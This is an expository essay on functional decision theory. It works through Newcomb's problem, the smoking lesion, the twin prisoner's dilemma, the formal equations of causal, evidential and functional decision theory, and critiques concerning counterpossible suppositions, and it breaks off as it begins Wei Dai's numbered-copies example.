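# Decision procedures as programs: what counts as a plan in functional decision theory

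## What is a Newcomb-type case, and why would a plan matter in one?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how to choose rationally given what one believes and wants. In most everyday choices, it gives the same advice as older theories. They disagree about a small family of problems called Newcomb-type cases, in which an agent's act correlates with something she cares about but does not cause it. Defenders of FDT hold that an agent in such a case should attend less to the single act than to the general procedure she uses to choose acts. Loosely put, she should ask which plan to run. "Plan" can mean several different things, and FDT's advice depends on which one is meant.

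### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has since left, put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including the predictor's record. Nozick wrote only that the prediction is "almost certainly" right. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the founding paper of FDT, set the accuracy at 99%, which lets us calculate the expected payoff of each choice.

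| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the two rows within each column. Taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, and the agent can't change which column she is in, because the predictor has gone. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option beats the other whatever the state of the world.

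The argument for taking one box goes by expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An agent who one-boxes has very probably met a predictor who foresaw it:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. With these payoffs the same calculation favours one-boxing as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%.

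Both sides can accept that a rational agent maximises expected value, but they disagree about which probability to use. The one-boxer uses the probability that box B is full *given* her choice, which is 0.99 if she takes it alone and 0.01 if she takes both. The two-boxer objects that her choice is only evidence of what is in the box, as a falling barometer is only evidence of rain. She therefore uses the same probability *q* that the box is full for both acts. On her calculation, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*.

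Each way of filling in the formula has become a general theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, so CDT favours two-boxing. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news, and in its standard form EDT favours one-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in 1978. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, and sides with efficacy. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

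Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates their view with a superintelligence that pays people for believing that the sky is green, where the payment doesn't make the belief any more reasonable.

### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem alone would seem to favor EDT. The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

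A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking doesn't change her chance of cancer and is worth $1,000 to her. An evidential decision theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the arterial lesion. Most people find her abstinence foolish. Smoking does cause cancer in the real world, which muddies intuitions, so Yudkowsky prefers a version with chewing gum and a gene. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups, but carriers are much more likely to chew it, so hearing that a friend had taken up gum would still be a reason to worry.

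The lesion problem is awkward for anyone who wants to one-box because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In both, a background fact that the act cannot affect determines who gets the million, and the agent then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Building on Gibbard and Harper, Yudkowsky and Soares show that renaming "full" as "alive" and "two-boxing" as "smoking" in an evidential agent's probabilities for the boxes gives the lesion problem with the same arithmetic: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. A theory based only on correlations therefore has to treat the two cases alike, as does one based only on causes. Evidential theorists one-box and abstain, while causal theorists two-box and smoke. One-boxing and smoking would do best on average, but no theory seems to support that combination.

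The smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about her arteries by giving in to it, so even on EDT she may smoke (the "tickle defence"). Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the problem "badly confused". They argue that nobody would smoke in a population of evidential decision theorists, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them would disappear. They discuss the case for its place in the history of the subject and advise philosophers to drop it. It is still useful as a contrast, because it contains a correlation but no predictor.

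### The psychological twin

The prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin is a Newcomb-type case without a predictor. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

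These are the four sums from the table of boxes. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. The source of the correlation is clear here, since both prisoners go through the same reasoning and so reach the same choice.

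### What changes if one can choose in advance

Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, but he asked those who disagreed why they ignore dominance in Newcomb's problem and follow it in cases like the lesion. Yudkowsky thought this was the right question. He began his first answer by supposing that the agent can bind herself beforehand with a resolution she cannot later undo.

A causal decision theorist would want a binding resolution to one-box if she were offered it before the predictor studied her. Without it, she expects to two-box and the predictor to foresee this, so her expected payoff is $11,000. With it, she expects $990,000. By CDT's own standards, she should pay up to $979,000 for the resolution, because at that early stage it causes the predictor to fill the box. She would turn down a binding resolution never to smoke, because it would deprive her of pleasure worth $1,000 without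 changing the condition of her arteries. The two cases look alike at the moment of action, but at this earlier stage they differ even for someone who cares only about causes.

A plan might matter in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to how the agent is disposed to choose, whereas the lesion in the smoking lesion problem does not. Most of the money goes to people who already had, when the predictor examined them, whatever leads a person to one-box.

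A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still two-box. Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she can call it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to act on it when the time comes to choose. She then faults the two-boxer for poor preparation, not for the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this distinction unnecessary. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to be someone who predictably does it without being bound. Much of the dispute over FDT is about whether that inference is sound.

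### Functional decision theory and where it came from

On FDT, an agent should regard her decision process as computing a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She then asks, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A function has the same output for the same input wherever it is computed, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. So when the agent imagines one-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor, who worked through an accurate model of her, got "one-box". When she imagines cooperating, she imagines her twin cooperating too. She need not believe that any signal travels back in time. When she imagines smoking, she does not imagine any change in her risk of cancer, because the lesion does not depend on a model of her reasoning. According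 to the introduction to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a published exchange between Nate Soares and a sceptical reader, when two agents who know that they both follow FDT meet in a prisoner's dilemma, each is in effect choosing for both.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Smoke | Defect |
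| EDT (standard form) | Take one box | Abstain | Cooperate |
| FDT | Take one box | Smoke | Cooperate |

The theory grew out of discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky had been referring to a "timeless decision theory" that he had not written up. Wei Dai had little hope that it would appear soon and offered his own proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. Any program that runs S on X will get Y, so choosing Y settles what happens in all of those programs. Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), within a week, and a book-length treatment followed in 2010.

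Dai's proposal later became known as "updateless decision theory". LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. By contrast, a timeless agent first updates on its observations and then asks what its computation should output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, singled out two ideas from this work as worth pursuing: choosing whole policies, and asking what would follow if a computation had a different output.

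In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to state what the timeless and updateless theories had in common. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, they invited Dai to join them, but he declined because he thought of his theory as closer to EDT, while the paper presents FDT as a relative of CDT, with logical dependence added to causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge similar ideas among academic philosophers, including David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn.

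### Act, intention, disposition, policy

In Newcomb's problem, we need to distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech. An *act* is what the agent does at a particular moment, such as taking box B and leaving box A. An *intention* is her mental state of having decided to do something. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, whether or not she has ever thought about it. A *policy* is a table that assigns an action to every observation she might make.

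Someone may fully intend to take one box but, on seeing the $1,000, give in and take both, as she always does. She has the intention to one-box but the disposition to two-box, so a competent predictor leaves box B empty. Someone who has never heard of the problem has no intention about it, but there may well be a fact about what she would do, and a predictor who knows her well could rely on that fact. Unlike an intention or a disposition, a policy is an abstract object rather than a state of a person. It specifies an action for every situation, while an agent may have dispositions for only some. This difference is hard to see in the standard problem, because the agent sees the same thing whether box B is full or empty, so the policy specifies only one action. If both boxes are transparent, the policy must specify what to do on seeing box B full and what to do on seeing it empty.

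"Plan" can mean an intention, a disposition or a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares use the terms "decision function" and "policy". The nearest thing to a plan in their theory is the map from inputs to outputs that the agent's decision process implements, which need not match what she would say she planned to do.

It is not obvious how much of a person's behavior such a map covers. It might include only her answer to the situation in front of her, or also her answers to situations that she knows never arose. It might or might not include what she does without deliberating, such as flinching or hitting back before she has thought. Such a response has the if-then form of a plan, and a predictor can exploit it as easily as a considered choice, but it may not come from a decision process. Other if-then responses depend on people's plans, as when someone will cooperate only with people who would cooperate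 with her, and then it is unclear whether the map is well defined.

The remaining difficulty is where the correlation comes from. In the stories so far, the predictor models the agent's reasoning, or the twin shares it. Suppose instead that the predictor ignores how the agent thinks and relies on a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers. The predictor might still be right 99% of the time, and the payoffs would be the same. The agent would then have to work out whether this was Newcomb's problem or a version of the smoking lesion problem with boxes.

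## What exactly does functional decision theory ask an agent to vary?

To choose between one box and two, an agent has to imagine doing each. At least one of these acts will never happen, so she has to decide what else would be different if it did. A causal decision theorist imagines changing her act and whatever it would cause, and holds everything else fixed. Someone who follows FDT imagines changing the output of the function that her decision process computes, along with everything that depends on that output. If a predictor relies on a gene, she therefore has to settle what "depends" means before she can decide what to do.

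### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the relation with two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on the first display can be fairly sure that the second will show the same number, because both machines compute addition and 7336 is the sum. She could be wrong, since a cosmic ray might have hit one of the circuits. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function.

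Two calculators can agree without an ordinary common cause. Any two on Earth share a good deal of history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still agree. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written a different number if the output had been different.

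Suppose that the Paris calculator is pink and that, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. The colours match just as the sums did, but the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. This correlation involves no subjunctive dependence, so an agent who follows FDT ignores it when she weighs her options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor's accurate model of the agent to the second calculator doing the sum, and the smoking lesion to the pink casing.

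Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy, saying it is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. They also borrow Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens, as between the letter "e" and the many e's on a page. A causal decision theorist varies a token, her own act on this occasion, while someone who follows FDT varies the type, and so every instance of it. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects, but they assume that there is a fact about when two systems compute the same function, which is itself a hard question.

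### The two equations

According to all three theories, an agent should maximise expected value. They differ on what "if" means in the question "How probable is this outcome if I perform this act?"

Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we may infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. A person who took the $100, however, would have been $99 poorer if she had taken the $1 instead. Evidential decision theorists use the first kind of "if", which is ordinary conditional probability, while causal and functional decision theorists use the second.

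To make the second kind precise, Yudkowsky and Soares use a method due to Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical treatment of causation. The agent's model of the world has two parts: a probability distribution *P* over a set of variables, and a graph *G* whose arrows show which variables affect which. The operation do(*X* = value) sets the variable *X* to that value, follows the arrows leading out of *X*, and recalculates everything it reaches. Everything else stays as it was, so the operation cuts *X* off from its own causes. With this operation, the two theories become:

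CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(**FDT(P, G, x)** = *a*))

*x* is what the agent has observed, and OBS is the variable that records it. ACT is the variable for what her body does. *V* is the value of the outcome to her, E is the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". In the agent's own model, the expression in bold names the variable for FDT's output when the inputs are this model and these observations.

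The equations differ in two places. CDT intervenes on ACT, a physical fact about the agent's body, whereas FDT intervenes on a mathematical fact about her decision function. The first equation also conditions on *x* separately, while the second includes *x* in the variable's name. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize the first difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They add that FDT still recommends acts and doesn't recommend that the agent acquire another algorithm.

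In the second equation, the agent finds the output of FDT by manipulating a variable that stands for that output. This isn't circular, because she can use the variable without knowing its value, just as a pupil can write "let *s* be the sum" before adding anything up. The variable's name also refers to the whole model, which itself contains the variable. This doesn't require an endless series of copies of the model nested inside one another, because Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) shows how to build a program that contains and uses an accurate description of itself. Programmers use this technique, called "quining", to write programs that print their own source code.

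Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to do without the graph. Their first version of the equation uses an operator called "true", which takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities as they would be if that sentence held:

FDT\*(*P*, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | true(**FDT(P, x)** = *a*))

With an operator that supposes a logical sentence true, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define this operator. Another version would condition on the logical sentence, as an evidential decision theorist would, but they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. So they take as given a graph *G* whose arrows show logical as well as causal dependence.

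Causal decision theorists need a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody had done this for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Much of the dispute about what the agent varies is therefore a dispute about *G*, since the rest of the calculation is arithmetic once the arrows are drawn.

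### Newcomb's problem through the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three agents: Eve, who follows EDT; Carl, who follows CDT; and Fiona, who follows FDT. In Fiona's graph, arrows run from the variable for FDT's output to both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and her act and the box's contents together determine what she gets. A separate chance variable makes the prediction correct 99% of the time.

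First she sets the output to "one-box". Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. Then she sets the output to "two-box". Her act becomes two-boxing, and that probability falls to 0.01. The usual argument for one-boxing uses the same probabilities, so the expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box.

| | What the agent does to her model | Chance that B is full: one-boxing / two-boxing | Expected value: one-boxing / two-boxing |
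|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | Conditions on the act | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Carl (CDT) | Intervenes on the act | *p* / *p* | *p* × $1,000,000 / *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fiona (FDT) | Intervenes on the function's output | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 / $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares give Eve's value for one-boxing as $999,000, but they appear to have meant $990,000, since they put the probability that her box is full at 0.99.

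Fiona can follow this reasoning in advance, so she is almost certain that she will one-box and 99% sure that box B is full. She still doesn't take both boxes, because she evaluates two-boxing by changing the output of the function, and in that scenario the box is probably empty. She doesn't hold her beliefs about the box fixed and change only the movement of her hands. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these scenarios to notes on scratch paper, because she builds them out of her beliefs but doesn't believe them.

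A causal decision theorist will say that this is the mistake, because the box's contents are already in place and two-boxing would get Fiona $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "more" depends on what one holds fixed. They compare imagining that Fiona's act changes while her function's output stays the same to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between her function's output and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes her worse off. Dominance is therefore not a neutral argument for two-boxing, since each theory has its own version of it, but this doesn't show that Fiona's scenarios are the right ones to use.

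The smoking lesion needs a different graph. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares formalise, the lesion changes the value the agent places on smoking from −$1 to $1,000. Since her preferences are part of her model, she might be running either of two functions, one for each set of preferences, and she can't tell which. The lesion determines which function's output controls her body, but it doesn't affect either output. Levinstein and Soares make the same point about a related case, arguing that an arrow from a lesion to the output of FDT would be an error because brain damage can't alter the value of a mathematical function.

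Suppose Fiona has the lesion. She varies the output of the function associated with the lesion, which is the one she is actually running. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and *q* her probability that she would smoke without it.

- Smoking: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refraining: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, because the probability of cancer is the same in both lines and she counts the pleasure of smoking only in the case where the function she is varying controls what she does.

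In these examples the agent knows which graph is correct. Levinstein and Soares also give a general formula for an agent who doesn't. She calculates the expected value under each graph and averages the results, weighted by how probable she thinks each graph is. Suppose she doesn't know whether her predictor models her reasoning or relies on a gene, and let *g* be her probability that the prediction depends on her decision function. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if it does, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if it doesn't, so one-boxing has the higher average whenever *g* is more than 1 in 980. With these payoffs, she should take one box even if she thinks it very unlikely that the predictor models her reasoning.

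### What an observation changes

In the standard problem the agent learns nothing before she chooses, so the second difference between the equations has no effect. It matters in the transparent version, where she can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that both boxes were full.

Suppose both boxes are full. Carl adds this to his beliefs and compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one. Eve gets the same figures, and both two-box. Fiona's model has one variable for FDT's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. Her observation determines which variable she intervenes on, but she doesn't use it to rule out scenarios in which the box is empty.

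She first sets her output on seeing a full box to "one-box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, so her act depends on the other variable, her output on seeing an empty box. If *q* is now the probability that she takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, she gets *q* × $1,000 on average in this case. Her expected payoff is therefore $990,000 + *q* × $10. Next she sets her output on seeing a full box to "two-box". With probability 0.99 she finds the box empty and again gets *q* × $1,000 on average, and with probability 0.01 she finds it full and gets $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is then $10,010 + *q* × $990. Taking both boxes is plainly right when B is empty, so *q* is 1, and the two payoffs are $990,010 and $11,000. She therefore takes only B when she sees that it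 is full, and leaves the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, although they say this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, objects that it describes this reasoning misleadingly. In places, the paper reads as though Fiona were asking what would happen if she took one box or two. By the normal rules of English, someone who looks at an empty box and asks what she would get by taking it alone should answer "nothing", so Fiona can't be asking that question. Schwarz also gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay. If FDT's output were "refuse", the threat would probably never arrive, so FDT would recommend refusing because of scenarios in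 which nobody refuses. He suggests that FDT's defenders drop all claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say instead that she supposes that FDT outputs a given act in a given problem. This seems right, and it matches the second equation better than some of the paper's prose does.

### Supposing something impossible

A function returns the same output for a given input in every possible world. If FDT outputs "one-box" given Fiona's model, it could not have output "two-box" given that model, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336. Her figure of $11,000 for two-boxing therefore depends on a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that we have no satisfactory account of how to reason with such conditionals, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

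Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, meant to avoid supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. The agent asks "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" instead of "What if my decision function had a different output?" She works out how well she would do with each function on a list, then does what the best one would do. Each of these suppositions looks possible, since she could have run another function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of her actual function, *d*. If she imagines using another function while the prediction still follows *d*, she loses the link between her act and the prediction. To keep it, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved like the other function, which again means supposing that *d* has an output it doesn't have.

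Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Fiona is almost certain that FDT one-boxes. They also remark that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, which is a closer parallel because that theorem has been proven. But that conditional is best known from the theorem's proof, which uses it to derive a contradiction.

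Schwarz's first worry starts from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be" whenever B follows mathematically from A, however absurd B may be. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if supposition works this way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply that box B is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square.

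Schwarz's second worry is about probabilities. An agent who supposes that FDT has a different output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms, or others equally basic, entail that FDT does *not* have that output. She is then certain of some premises and certain that a consequence of them is false, which violates the laws of probability. This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected value. But it assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something, and that she treats an act as occurring when she supposes it. Schwarz doubts that FDT meets the first condition, and the blackmail case suggests that it fails the second.

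Yudkowsky and Soares can partly answer both worries with the graph. When Fiona intervenes on a variable, she recalculates only what its arrows lead to instead of deducing everything that follows from its new value, so round squares never come up. Her probabilities can also stay coherent as long as her model has no variables for the axioms that would contradict the supposition. The models in the paper meet this condition because Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately keep them as simple as possible. If a fuller model had variables for the individual steps by which FDT reaches its output, Fiona would need to know which steps should change along with the output. Pearl's method can determine this only if the arrows are already in place.

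Another defence is that every theory of choice faces the same difficulty. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers any deterministic procedure *f* that always picks the best act. If the best act in problem *x* is *b*, then *f*(*x*) = *b*, and no other output is possible. But to find out that *b* is best, the procedure has to evaluate some other act *c*, and for Topper this means working out what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c*.

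Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to CDT. Suppose that Carl faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had he taken one box, he says that he would have left with nothing, which describes a scenario in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists have to imagine anything impossible. He says that when they consider one-boxing, they consider a scenario in which the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, not one in which it outputs two-boxing and she takes one box anyway.

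The disagreement depends on an ambiguity in "the agent's decision function". The phrase can name a particular function, whose outputs could not have been different, or it can mean "whichever function the agent runs", and she might have run another one. "The number of people in this room" is ambiguous in the same way. If there are twelve people in the room, the number of people there could have been odd, even though twelve could not. Carl needs only the second reading. He supposes that he takes one box, and it doesn't matter to him which function would have led him to do so. Topper's argument shows that the other act is impossible *given* that the agent runs *f* on *x*, not that it is impossible in itself. An agent who follows FDT needs the first reading, because the predictor, the twin and the aliens are all supposed to be computing that particular function.

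Varying only the act also has a drawback, which Levinstein and Soares illustrate with a case based on one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will go to that city, and his predictions are never wrong. She values survival at $1,000 and can go to either city for free. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Carl treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he concludes that at least one city gives him a 50% or better chance of survival and is worth at least $500. The coin is worth only $499 after its $1 price, so he turns it down and is certain to die. Fiona sees that Death will be in whichever city she chooses, which makes each city worth $0, so she buys the coin.

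Most readers will think Fiona is right. But Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might also recommend the coin, and Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory goes wrong in such cases. The example is strong evidence that an agent should vary more than her act, but weaker evidence that she should also vary the output of a mathematical function.

### Schwarz's alternative

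Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is "the kind of agent who chooses A" in the problem she faces. This supposition could be true or false, because some possible agents choose A. Those agents might not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why this should matter. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without explaining why, that the agent is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed in every scenario she considers.

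The change lets the agent's probabilities stay coherent, since she no longer supposes anything that contradicts arithmetic. It still favours one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem, because if she had been a one-boxing kind of person all along, the predictor who examined her would probably have noticed and filled the box.

Schwarz's supposition is close to FDT′, but the argument against FDT′ has less force against Schwarz's version. That argument assumes that the prediction follows *d* whatever function the agent runs. But if the predictor examines the agent, the prediction depends on what kind of agent she is. The argument works better where the prediction doesn't come from examining the agent, for example if the predictor merely knows that she follows FDT and works out what the theory recommends.

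The supposition also changes fewer facts about the world, which helps in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. An agent knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having a child, even though this will make the agent miserable. If the agent supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice doesn't change, and he can remain childless and content.

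A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible as described, because the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way, so the father would have chosen not to have a child. Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Applying it would require a graph showing whether the two men's choices depend on one output or two.

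Schwarz's supposition has a drawback in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If a prisoner supposes that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, it isn't clear that the other prisoner's choice changes too. If the other prisoner is her clone, one might trace the difference back to their shared origin and conclude that both would have been cooperative. But a stranger on the far side of the universe who happens to reason in the same way shares no origin with her, so a supposition about her alone leaves the stranger unchanged. Under FDT, the prisoner cooperates in both cases because she varies the function that both people compute. Schwarz's supposition therefore loses cooperation between agents with no common history, which was one of the attractions of subjunctive dependence.

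It also leaves open how long the agent should suppose that she has been the kind who chooses A. If she supposes that she became that kind only this morning, the predictor examined her before she was. If she supposes that she has been that kind all her life, much of her past may have to change, including other choices that the same trait would have affected. Schwarz's third worry about FDT is a similar problem. A claim about what FDT outputs is not limited to a particular time or place, and we have no good models of how to suppose such general claims, even when they could be true. If the agent supposes that FDT has a different output in one problem, she also has to know whether its outputs in other problems stay the same. If they don't, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

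### Recent work on impossible suppositions

Logicians who study counterpossibles disagree about whether they are all true. On the standard accounts of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, they are all trivially true because no possible world makes the "if" clause true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the problem with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. FDT needs a distinction of this kind. It must count "if FDT had output two-box, the box would probably be empty" as true and the same conditional with "full" in place of "empty" as false.

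Huang and Wen handle impossible suppositions by adding impossible worlds, which they sort into two groups. In the first, classical logic still holds but some deeper necessity fails, as in a world where gold has atomic number 50. In the second, logic fails. Each sentence there is true or false independently of the others, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false. A selection function picks out the worlds relevant to each "if" clause, and the conditional is true when its "then" clause holds in all of them. In the stronger of their two systems, the function must always pick out at least one world, so that conditionals with an impossible "if" clause aren't all true by default. They prove that both systems are sound, complete and decidable.

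To use this logic for FDT, one would first have to decide whether a false claim about a function's output belongs with the failures of logic or in the first group. If it belongs with the failures of logic, nothing guarantees that Fiona can still reason normally after supposing it. If it belongs in the first group, she can, but some axioms of arithmetic, or some facts about how the function works, must then be false in the worlds she considers, and the selection function has to determine which. The selection function therefore plays the same role as *G* in the FDT equation, and someone has to supply both from outside. The logic also assigns truth values, whereas Fiona needs probabilities such as 0.99 and 0.01. It answers the objection that every counterpossible must be trivially true, but it doesn't give her a way to work out what would change.

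Other recent proposals concern the graph or avoid the need for one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls the notion of causality in decision theory ambiguous and proposes structural equation models as a common foundation. In these models, an equation determines each variable from chance and the variables that directly affect it. Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem already has this form. Writing out the equations makes clear what an intervention does, but it doesn't show that the equation linking the prediction to FDT's output is the right one.

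*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learning agents that are part of the world they predict. It mentions FDT as a candidate but builds on a form of EDT. Its agents estimate the consequences of their acts from ordinary conditional probabilities, so they don't need arrows or impossible suppositions. However, they treat matching colours the same way as matching sums unless further evidence removes one of the two correlations.

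## Is a plan one answer, or a whole table of answers?

The FDT equation takes one set of observations and returns one act. When Fiona sees a full box, she varies her output for "full" but not for "empty", so her plan in this sense is a single answer. But a function has an output for every input, and someone who predicts her may care about several of them. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT, which compares whole policies, gives different advice in some dilemmas with more than one agent. They don't give an example, but Wei Dai had already found one while working on his own theory.

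### Two numbered copies

Dai imagines that someone has copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Both run the same decision procedure and want the largest possible total.

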